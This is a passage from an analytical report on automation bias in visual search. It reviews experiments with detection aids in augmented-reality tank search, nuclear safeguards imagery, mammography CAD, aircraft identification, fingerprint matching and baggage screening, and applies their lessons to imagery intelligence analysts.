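*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) found much less harm in an experiment with unmarked tanks. It analyzed results from 140 students and online workers who clicked on every tank they could find in computer-generated grassland. Icons floated over some objects to imitate an augmented-reality display for soldiers. The researchers scripted the icons to be right between 25 and 100 percent of the time. The icons' errors were all unmarked tanks for one group and all marked houses for the other.

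People in the unmarked-tank group never missed significantly more tanks than they did with no icons, even when 27 of the 36 tanks were unmarked. They made up for the poor aid by searching longer. The group with marked houses searched for less time as the errors increased, and was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the other group. Every tank in that group had an icon, so these people overlooked targets that the aid had marked correctly, which is an effect of false alarms rather than an omission error. Both groups trusted the aid about equally, so the group it harmed more seems not to have noticed the harm.

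The result for unmarked tanks is more convincing for unreliable aids than for reliable ones. When the icons were 85 percent reliable, 30 of the 36 tanks had icons and six did not. Suppose someone misses 10 percent of tanks unaided, but with the icons finds all 30 marked tanks and misses three of the six unmarked ones. Their overall miss rate would fall to about 8 percent, even though they missed half of the tanks the machine missed. Monfort and colleagues report misses across all tanks together, so their results can't rule this out.

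Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear security, looked separately at targets the machine had missed. They were interested in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material. Most participants were online workers, and much of the research used a standard laboratory task in which participants decided whether a cloudy gray image contained a letter T with a centered crossbar among L-like shapes with off-center crossbars. A simulated classifier drew boxes around supposed Ts.

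*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants working without the classifier's boxes missed the T in 28 percent of the images that contained one. With the classifier's help, participants often missed more than half of the Ts it failed to mark. As the classifier's overall accuracy rose from 50 to 95 percent, they responded faster and were less likely to catch its errors, whether missed targets or wrong boxes.

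Their total accuracy still improved with a better classifier. Suppose a detector misses 200 targets and people catch 60 percent of them, so 80 are lost. If a better detector misses 50 and people catch only 40 percent, 30 are lost. Fewer targets are lost with the better detector, even though its users catch a smaller share of the targets it misses.

People catch wrong boxes more easily than missing ones. Gastelum and colleagues' explanation is that a person can reject a wrong box just by looking inside it, but has to search the whole image for an unmarked target and may still not find it. The team therefore recommends setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

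Monfort and colleagues, by contrast, warn that soldiers who turn up a detector's sensitivity could miss more real targets. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The tanks stood unobstructed in the open, while the Ts were hard to find even without an aid. Monfort and colleagues also began by showing every participant a very unreliable aid, which gave participants a reason to keep looking. They suggest that the pattern might reverse in a harder search. Much overhead imagery is closer to the Sandia task in difficulty, so tolerating some false alarms seems the better starting point, until there are so many boxes that analysts start ignoring the correct ones.

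Another experimental condition shows a weakness in yes-or-no tests. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, another report of the Sandia experiments, some images contained an unmarked T and a box around an L elsewhere. Someone who accepted the L as the target would answer "target present" and be correct without having seen the T. An intelligence report with the same mistake would give the right number of launchers but the wrong location, so tests for analysts should ask where the target is.

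The Sandia researchers also tested a task closer to real safeguards work, in which people looked for cooling towers in ordinary photographs with help from a classifier that was right 80 percent of the time. When the classifier missed a tower, novices did worse than without it, but a small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts did about the same. People who know a target well may not be misled by a missing cue, or the towers may have been too easy for the experts. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, by Divis and colleagues on the same team, also found different patterns in a safeguards task and a general search task, so the figures from the letter task shouldn't be applied directly to satellite images.

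### Why overhead imagery makes omissions likely

People miss many objects in satellite images even without a machine to distract them. In a 2021 experiment, 417 online workers searched such images for objects like planes, ships and storage tanks. With an example in view, they had to mark every object of the same type. They found 68 percent of the objects, and 34 percent of their marks were wrong. In a second experiment, 249 people searched a selection of the same images and found 72 percent.

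Participants had the most trouble with small objects. The objects they found had, on average, the area of a square about 139 pixels on a side, compared with 83 pixels for those they missed. They also tended to mark larger objects earlier. If a detector also tends to miss small objects, the analyst and the software will miss many of the same things, and the analyst will be a poorer check on the software than their separate error rates suggest.

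Analysts also seldom know how many targets a scene contains. A person looking for one lost aircraft can stop after finding it, but a person counting vehicles at a base can't be sure when they have found them all. Radiology and laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people who spot one conspicuous target then miss a less conspicuous one. Some stop searching too soon, and others fail to recognize the second target.

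The satellite experiment gives only weak support for this. The share of objects missed rose slightly with the number of objects in the image (a correlation of 0.12), but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for size and position. The number of objects found seemed to level off beyond about ten per image. However, only 3 percent of the images had more than ten, so this could easily be chance.

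Machine cues could plausibly make early stopping worse, because a box gives the analyst a first find before the search begins. An analyst who confirms it already has something to report and may feel that the scene is finished. The satellite experiments used no machine aid, and participants in the Sandia letter task reported only whether a target was present, so neither can test this directly.

When targets are rare, analysts have less incentive to search the images that the software did not flag. In the hypothetical search from the first section, the roughly 9,880 unflagged tiles contained only two targets. At the online workers' typical pace of about eight seconds per image, checking all of those tiles would take about 22 hours, and someone who finds 70 percent of targets would expect to find one or two. Radiologists face a similar problem with cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD)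 software leaves unmarked on mammograms.

The real search would also be duller than the experiment. Every image the online workers saw contained at least one target, so those who looked carefully regularly found something. An analyst searching unflagged tiles could go days without finding anything, and each empty tile would make a quick glance seem more reasonable.

### Counting omissions in real work

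None of the studies in this section identifies its participants as working imagery analysts. Most participants were students or online workers, along with 16 military personnel and a few nuclear experts. Professionals might miss fewer unmarked targets because they know what belongs in a scene, or more because they work with the same software for months and see that it is usually right. The students in the headset experiment, by contrast, used each cue for only 12 trials.

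Agencies would struggle to settle this from their own records, because an omission error leaves no report to review. A unit can count commission errors by checking its analysts' reports against later imagery or other sources. In the invented search, the analyst filed 38 reports, 20 of them wrong, and a colleague could recheck all 38 in a day or two. To find the omissions, the colleague would have to go back through the 9,880 tiles that produced no report.

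Sampling does not help much when targets are this rare. If the unit reexamined 1,000 of the unflagged tiles at random, the sample would have about an 81 percent chance of containing neither of the two missed targets. In that case, the audit would find no omissions, and the detector would look better than it is. The reviewers would also need to work without the original boxes, or they could repeat the same mistake.

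A unit could instead plant known targets in the imagery and count how many its analysts miss. The targets have to look real, include types that the software fails to mark, and be few enough that analysts don't search harder than usual. To attribute a miss to the software, the unit would still have to show the same target to comparable analysts working without it.

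## What radiology learned from computer-aided detection

In breast screening, researchers can count omission errors without planting targets. A cancer that someone misses on a mammogram is usually found later, when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Researchers can then go back to the image and see what the software marked and what the person reading it decided. Like imagery analysts, mammogram readers are trained people who search cluttered images for small, rare targets.

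Breast cancer is rare among women who are screened. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 American screening examinations, which included 3,159 women with breast cancer, or about five per thousand examinations. CAD software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. US regulators approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, and by 2012 readers used it on most screening mammograms in the research network they studied.

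Radiologists use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, the share of cancers that lead to a recall, rather than the d′ of signal detection theory. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy women who are recalled.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial of a CAD program called ImageChecker, 50 professionals read 180 cases both with and without the software. On average it made no difference. But the software had failed on only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show what people do when it is wrong.

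*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases in which the software failed much more often. Thirty had cancer. ImageChecker had marked the cancer in ten of them, marked only other spots in 11, and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output and recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. The software could have caused the low rate, or the cancers could have been hard to see, so the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

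| Type of case | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81 | 90 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21 | 46 |
| Healthy, marked | 92 | 87 |
| Healthy, no marks | 94 | 88 |

Six experienced readers later reviewed these cancers, knowing where each one was, and the team used their answers to exclude six cases as probably undetectable. On the remaining unmarked cancers, readers were right 33 percent of the time with CAD and 54 percent without it.

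The full set of unmarked cases gives a d′ of about 1.07 without CAD and 0.75 with it, while the criterion, c, rises from 0.64 to 1.18, meaning that readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall. Most of the drop in detection came from this higher criterion. If readers with CAD had kept it but discriminated as well as those without CAD, they would have caught about 26 percent of the unmarked cancers instead of 21 percent. Their reluctance also spared some healthy women a recall. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some readers had noticed an abnormality and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Others may have cut their search short, which would help explain the lower d′.

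The team could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The CAD group also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, though this difference was not statistically significant. If those nine points reflect a general difference between the groups, the missing marks could explain about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers.

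The readers had reasonable grounds for relying on the software. All 20 in the CAD group had taken part in the earlier trial, where between 8 and 25 percent of the unmarked cases in each set were cancers. In the new set, 33 percent were, and nobody told the readers that the software had become less dependable. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. An imagery detector could deteriorate in the same way when a new type of vehicle appears, and its users might well rate it more highly because it shows fewer distracting marks.

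### Which readers gained and which lost

The British trial found no effect on average, but CAD could still have helped some readers and hurt others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed its data to look for such differences in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They scored each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader by hit rate minus false alarm rate without CAD. They used regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

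With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or roughly 32 more correct recalls. The six most discriminating readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with it, or roughly 13 fewer correct recalls.

The loss among the best readers is worth investigating, but the evidence for it is weak. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-off between the groups after looking at the results, and one group had only six people. People who score highest in one session have usually had some luck, so they tend to score lower in the next whatever software they use. The researchers doubted that this explains the result, because readers' overall ability was not significantly related to their hit rate (p = .08), but with 50 readers that is weak evidence against the explanation. The effect also stopped being significant when they separated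 the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from those it had not. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a small study of seven breast radiologists and 13 residents, does not support the finding either, since the hit rate rose by about three points in both groups.

A more important result of the reanalysis for imagery units is that CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones, so it helped least with the cancers that people most needed help finding. People may have no way to notice when they and the software miss the same items. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff at a tuberculosis screening program in Manila said they examined an X-ray more thoroughly when they disagreed with the software and felt more confident when they agreed with it. If they do work this way, they will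 not re-examine a case that both they and the software have missed.

### CAD in ordinary clinics

Marks also make readers more likely to recall women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reread old mammograms that had originally passed as normal, some from women who were later found to have cancer. With CAD, they identified more of the cancers but also recalled more healthy women. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms carried larger marks. The size of the marks may have influenced them, but larger marks may also have covered tissue that looked more suspicious.

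A 2007 study looked for the same effects in everyday practice at 43 American mammography facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. After adoption, those seven recalled more healthy women and performed about 20 percent more biopsies per examination. They found 4.20 cancers per thousand examinations, compared with 4.15 before. Their hit rate rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but only 156 women with cancer were screened after adoption, and the rise was not statistically significant.

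Prominent radiologists objected to the study's design and conclusions, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection*, though they agreed that misuse of CAD was a concern. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same clinics, and most of the radiologists in the study were new to the software.

Lehman and colleagues answered some of these objections by studying digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. CAD still brought no improvement. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with it and 87.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the false alarm rates were almost identical. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, often because they worked at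 more than one site, caught a significantly lower share of cancers with it.

The hit and false alarm rates in the next table come from the three studies, and the d′ and c values follow from the formulas in the first section.

| Readers | Hit rate, with / without CAD | False alarm rate, with / without | d′, with / without | c, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists rereading old images | .421 / .322 | .239 / .169 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.71 |
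| Seven facilities, after and before adoption | .840 / .804 | .128 / .098 | 2.13 / 2.15 | 0.07 / 0.22 |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways | .833 / .896 | .093 / .104 | 2.29 / 2.52 | 0.18 / 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the software made readers more willing to recall patients but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The boxes from the 80 percent aid had much the same effect on the Israeli radar analysts. (The 2007 study also compared all 43 facilities, adjusting for patients and radiologists, and found lower overall accuracy with CAD.) In the third row, readers became more reluctant to recall patients, like Alberdi's readers facing unmarked cases. Both shifts make sense if readers treat a mark as a reason to recall and a missing mark as a reason not to. The direction of the shift would then depend on how many marks the software makes and how much readers trust it when it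 marks nothing.

Lehman and colleagues warn that the third row comes from a subgroup, and that clinics may have used CAD on harder cases. The radiologists in this subgroup read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. At the overall rate of cancer, that is about 230 cancers, or two per radiologist.

### Rare cancers and the order of reading

The rarity of cancer among screened women explains much of the gap between CAD's early promise and its results in clinics. Lehman and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer in every thousand women. To find it, the radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has dismissed that many may well dismiss the correct one too, which would be under-use.

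*The message matters*, a study of search for rare cancers, describes an "over-reliance effect" in earlier experiments. A correct CAD mark reduces misses, but when the software marks the wrong place or nothing at all, people miss more cancers than they would without it. The paper cites a study by Drew and colleagues, among other work, for this effect.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that wrong marks can also affect people who find the cancer. In one of its experiments, participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when a wrong mark was on the screen. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not others.

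The risk of missing cancers depends partly on when people see the computer's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared showing the marks with the mammogram to showing them only after participants had searched the image and given an answer, which they could then change. Searching first reduced misses overall without increasing false alarms. Some researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would search carelessly if they knew help was coming.

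However, when participants searched first, they missed 11 percent of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6 percent when the marks were there from the start. If software correctly marks 80 of 100 cancers, searching first would make participants miss about four more of those 80, so it would be worthwhile only if it helped them find more than four additional cancers among the other 20. If the software correctly marks 98, searching first could not increase the total found, because only two other cancers would remain. These were psychology experiments on search, so the percentages may not hold for radiologists, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

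Telling readers to look at the image first may not be enough. The British trial's organizers and Alberdi's team both told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output, but neither made them commit to an answer before they saw the marks.

Image readers also have to know which of the software's error rates applies to the case. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer after learning the system's result and its false alarm rate. They took that rate into account when the result was positive but not when it was negative, which is roughly right. Suppose five women in a thousand have cancer and the software catches 85 percent of cancers. If its false alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, the chance of cancer after a positive result falls from about 8 percent to 2 percent, while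 the chance after a negative result stays near 0.1 percent. The relevant error rate after a negative result is how often the software misses cancers, and an analyst looking at an unmarked scene likewise needs to know the software's miss rate.

### Newer software

Far more accurate AI systems have replaced ImageChecker and programs like it, but better software does not by itself make people better at catching its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion while a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones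 about 25 percent and very experienced ones about 45 percent.

Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that his team had expected wrong predictions to influence less experienced radiologists especially. The large drop in accuracy among the most experienced is harder to dismiss, though there were only a handful of them. The experiment had no unaided condition, so some errors may have occurred because the images were difficult. The first images all carried correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as a reliable product would.

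In a larger study, however, years of practice, specialty and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed how AI changed the performance of 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays, and found that weaker readers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Wrong AI predictions made radiologists' judgments worse. A unit that gives its detector only to junior analysts, or only to senior ones, can't assume those analysts will benefit most.

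The best evidence on whole screening programs now comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest scores, on which the software also marked suspicious areas.

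Kristina Lång's group at Lund University published the cancer and workload results in 2025. The AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. The false alarm rates were almost the same, at 1.5 percent with the AI procedure and 1.4 percent under standard reading.

Those results left open whether a low score made the single radiologist complacent enough to miss cancers. In 2026, the researchers published results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per thousand). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse than the standard one.

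This is a far better record than CAD's, but it does not mean that the radiologists resisted the software's errors. MASAI compared two procedures, and the AI procedure could have done better even if radiologists accepted every low score without question, provided the scores were good enough. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment likewise did better overall with an aid whose mistakes they usually followed. The overall result may be all that matters to a screening service, but an intelligence agency has more reason to care about individual mistakes because an opponent can cause them.

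### How far the comparison holds

| | Breast screening | Imagery intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Small, faint signs in cluttered tissue | Small objects in cluttered terrain |
| Rarity | About five cancers per thousand examinations | Often as rare or rarer in wide-area search |
| Reading order | Marks can appear before or after a first reading | The same choice |
| Confirmed answer | Biopsy or later diagnosis | Often none, or only years later |
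| Opponent | None | Camouflage, decoys, movement between passes |
| Target types | Change slowly | New vehicles, sites and methods |
| Record of outcomes | Cancer registries | No common register |

The first three rows are good reason to take radiology's findings seriously, and those findings don't depend on the target being a tumor. A missing mark can lead a trained reader to dismiss a target, false marks greatly outnumber correct ones when targets are rare, and reading the image first without the marks offers some protection when the software isn't too accurate.

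An opponent can change how often a detector misses. Tumors don't change in response to the software, so a miss rate measured on last year's patients is a fair guide to this year's. But a missile unit that discovers which netting defeats a detector will put that netting over every launcher it has. Alberdi's test, in which the software failed on 20 of 30 cancers, is a more realistic picture of a detector that someone is trying to fool, though critics can fairly object that it was nothing like a clinic.

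New target types have a similar effect without any deception, and an agency may not find out for a long time. The British group's software became much less dependable within a single test set, and several readers didn't notice. Researchers could tell them because every case had a proven diagnosis.

Researchers could count the interval cancers in MASAI because Swedish women went to a doctor and the health system recorded what the doctor found. An agency that ran the same trial on its imagery analysts could report that they found more launchers and opened fewer images. But it would usually be unable to count the launchers that both the analyst and the software missed, and that number could rise even as the other two figures improved.

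## Whether experience and expertise protect analysts

Years of practice did not reliably predict which radiologists would cope well with AI. One reason may be that "experience" can mean skill at the task, knowledge of AI or familiarity with a particular tool. A veteran imagery analyst may recognize missile launchers at a glance but know almost nothing about how a neural network learns, and may have used the unit's detector for only two days. Each kind of experience could change how someone responds to a wrong cue, and not necessarily in the same direction.

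Expertise should help analysts catch software errors, because someone who can recognize a launcher unaided can see that the software has marked a water tank instead. But Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report on fingerprint examiners, argue that experts work efficiently because they attend selectively and recognize patterns automatically, and that these habits can make them overlook information. If so, experts are better able than novices to check a cue but may be less likely to do it.

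Knowledge of AI could also either reduce or increase automation bias. Someone who knows how classifiers fail should watch for failures, but someone who knows only a little about AI may simply be impressed by it.

### Knowing a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people's reliance on AI would rise and then fall as they learned more about it. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate how much they know. In 2022 they tested the prediction on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

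Each participant saw ten aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, without using a real classifier.

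Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from their knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (exposure to AI through news, friends or study) and experience (programming and use of AI applications). The table gives the predicted percentage of answers that people changed after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
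| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| All combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

The curve rises and falls, but few participants were at its far end. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 percent at the bottom right of the curve is a statistical model's prediction for people with high scores, who were rare in the study.

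Changing an answer was also not necessarily an error, since the advice was sometimes right. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. In this group, about half of the switches by those with little AI background replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. The better-informed participants seem to have been both less inclined to switch and more selective about when they did.

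Skill at the task also made a modest difference. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for people who got all five. But few people were skilled, and the average practice score was 53 percent, when guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50 percent. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice.

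### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted commission errors only in the easier rounds.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). The paper's statistical model estimates these rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The model covers only trials in which the AI was wrong, while the lower figures appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice. The trial counts roughly fit that reading, and halving them gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent, very close to the model's estimates. The higher pair is therefore the better guide to how often people switch to a wrong AI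 answer when given one.

Even the higher pair of figures may understate the gap between the cadets and the public. Participants whose first answer was wrong had already given the AI's wrong answer, so they couldn't switch to it. In practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about 10 percent of the time when they could have, and the public about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

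The paper suggests that military training and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. They did know more about AI, and their views of it were more mixed. They were likelier than the public to find it exciting, likelier to worry about its dangers, and much less likely to think it more accurate than people. But in the model, AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, and neither did attitudes to AI, practice score, age or sex. Being a cadet did. (The model looked for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 data.)

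A more mundane explanation is effort. Members of the public scored 52 percent in practice rounds that had no time limit, gave immediate feedback, and required only matching three visible features to a guide. Many of them may not have been trying hard, and someone who has barely looked at an aircraft has no reason to stick with their first answer. The cadets volunteered after their course director invited them, and their small bonus depended on finishing the survey. The model adjusts for practice scores, but those scores come from only five questions and measure attention crudely.

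The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described, changing 8.5 percent of their answers when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training and 4.6 percent when it was supposedly still being tested. The public changed between 11 and 12 percent under either description. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right under both descriptions, so the description didn't help participants spot bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would make sense to give a thoroughly tested system more weight. Analysts who do so depend on the tests having been done honestly and on images like their own.

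### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public, regardless of who advised them. Whether this reflects good judgment or stubbornness depends on how often they rejected correct advice.

The paper's figures for under-use, labelled "algorithm aversion", are 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but they probably don't measure under-use. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials. If the AI was right in about half of the 516, as the design implies, the cadets "rejected" its correct advice 89 percent of the time. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in almost nine out of ten trials where the AI was right, even though these were the easier rounds of a task with two possible answers.

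The likely explanation is that the researchers counted agreement as rejection, because they defined following advice as switching to it. If a cadet correctly answered "friendly", the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it, that would count as rejecting correct advice. The paper leaves this unclear. It states that the analysis used only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude such cases, but the number of trials is about twice what that filter should leave. It doesn't report the accuracy of first answers in the test rounds, so readers can't work out the true rate.

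The comparison has other limits. The researchers did not assign anyone to military training, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways that the survey did not measure. The samples are three years apart, and the public one comes from nine countries. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Cadets are not analysts, and an experiment with ten aircraft can't show how people perform after a career of looking at aircraft.

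### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners do have that kind of career. When police find a print at a crime scene, software searches a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then compares each candidate with the print. The work closely resembles that of an analyst who receives a ranked list of possible matches for a vehicle or a face.

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 3,680 lists of candidate matches as part of their normal casework. The examiners did not know they were in a study. A conventional search algorithm of the time produced the lists, which had 10 or 20 candidates each. About half contained the true match, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons and had to give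 a verdict on every candidate, even after finding a match.

The examiners missed 27.4 percent of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive. According to the published abstract, the match's position affected these errors, but in Dror and Wertheim's full report the miss rates did not differ significantly by position. Examiners missed 26 percent of matches at the top of the list, 28 percent near the top, 31 percent near the bottom and 26 percent at the very bottom. They did spend longer on a match at the top, and when they made a comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was lower down. A low rank, like a missing box on an image, may therefore have given examiners a reason not to look hard.

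Another experiment of the same size in the report weakens that evidence. It also varied the true match's position in the list, but position had no significant overall effect on either misses or time.

False identifications were much rarer. Examiners made 49, about one for every 75 lists, and most involved the first or second candidate. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, when at most one could be correct, and the error may have been a misclick. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the list.

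The ranking may not have caused these errors, since the software puts the most similar prints first and similar prints are easier to confuse. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top when the true match was further down the same list. This suggests that similarity isn't the whole explanation, but an examiner can find a look-alike convincing wherever it appears. In their second experiment, they shuffled the order of some lists, and false identifications were still more common near the top. This is better evidence that ranking contributes to errors, though there were only 31 false identifications.

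The study included no novices and no unranked lists, so it can't show how much the examiners' expertise protected them. Its results show that experienced professionals can be very reluctant to declare a wrong match and still miss over a quarter of the right ones. The examiners' caution may be part of their training, since a false identification can send an innocent person to prison. Analysts in an imagery unit that punishes false reports more severely than missed targets might show the same pattern of errors.

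### When the machine finds the look-alikes

Skills people learned without a machine may also mislead them when they start using one. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American named Brandon Mayfield. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, a later review attributed the error partly to confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the two prints. Dror and Wertheim point out that the similarity arose partly because the software had searched tens of millions of prints.

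Suppose one print in ten million is similar enough to the crime-scene print to fool an examiner. If detectives supply the prints of five suspects, the examiner will almost certainly not see a look-alike. If software searches 50 million prints, it will find about five and rank them near the top of its list. The examiner is as skilled as before, but a degree of similarity that used to be strong evidence of a match no longer is. Dror and Wertheim found no guidance in the profession on how examiners should adjust their standards for this.

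Imagery analysts face the same change when a detector starts searching a whole country on their behalf. An analyst who learned to recognize launchers at known missile bases was studying places where launcher-shaped objects usually were launchers. The detector selects the most launcher-like objects from millions of farms, depots and building sites, and most of the objects it selects will not be launchers. A veteran who trusts a first impression could do worse on those images than a novice who checks each one, although none of these experiments tested that.

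### Baggage screeners and students

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared how 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students searched for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Half of each group had a simulated aid that could put a red frame around a suspected weapon. The aid was right 75 percent of the time. It always gave an alert when there was a weapon, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or gave an alert for a harmless bag. Participants could turn the frames off.

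The d′ and c values in the table are the published group means. The hit and false alarm rates are approximations derived from those means.

| Group | d′, with / without aid | c, with / without | Hit rate, with / without | False alarm rate, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.33 / 2.29 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 84% / 76% | 9% / 6% |
| Students | 1.49 / 1.15 | 0.30 / 0.63 | 67% / 48% | 15% / 11% |

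The aid made the students better at telling weapons from harmless objects, but it only made the screeners more willing to report a weapon, much as the most precise aid did with the Israeli Air Force analysts. The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, which contradicts its c values. With about 15 people in each condition, the difference between the two groups' gains in sensitivity (d′) was just short of statistical significance.

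The screeners also agreed with the aid more often than the students did. They stopped 76 percent of the bags it flagged for a weapon, compared with 58 percent for the students, and passed 96 percent of the bags it cleared, compared with 88 percent. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm decisions they had already made.

Those figures may be weak evidence of reliance, however, because people who are good at a task will agree more often with any reasonably accurate machine, even if they ignore it. If three-quarters of the bags with an alert contained a weapon, the unaided results in the table imply that screeners would have stopped about 59 percent of those bags and students about 39 percent, even if both groups had ignored the alerts. That 20-point gap is slightly larger than the 18 points the researchers observed. By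 the same reasoning, screeners would have passed 94 percent of the bags without an alert and students 89 percent, which is also close to the real figures. The researchers did not report results for right and wrong alerts separately, which would be needed to tell whether the screeners were more easily misled.

It is harder to explain by skill alone why three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never turned it on, while all 15 students used it. The screeners were far more confident in their own ability, rating it at 7.5 out of 10 against the students' 4.4. As in the orange juice plant, people who trust their own judgment may see less need for automation. That would protect them from the aid's mistakes, but how many weapons they missed without it would depend on their actual skill.

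### Experience with one tool

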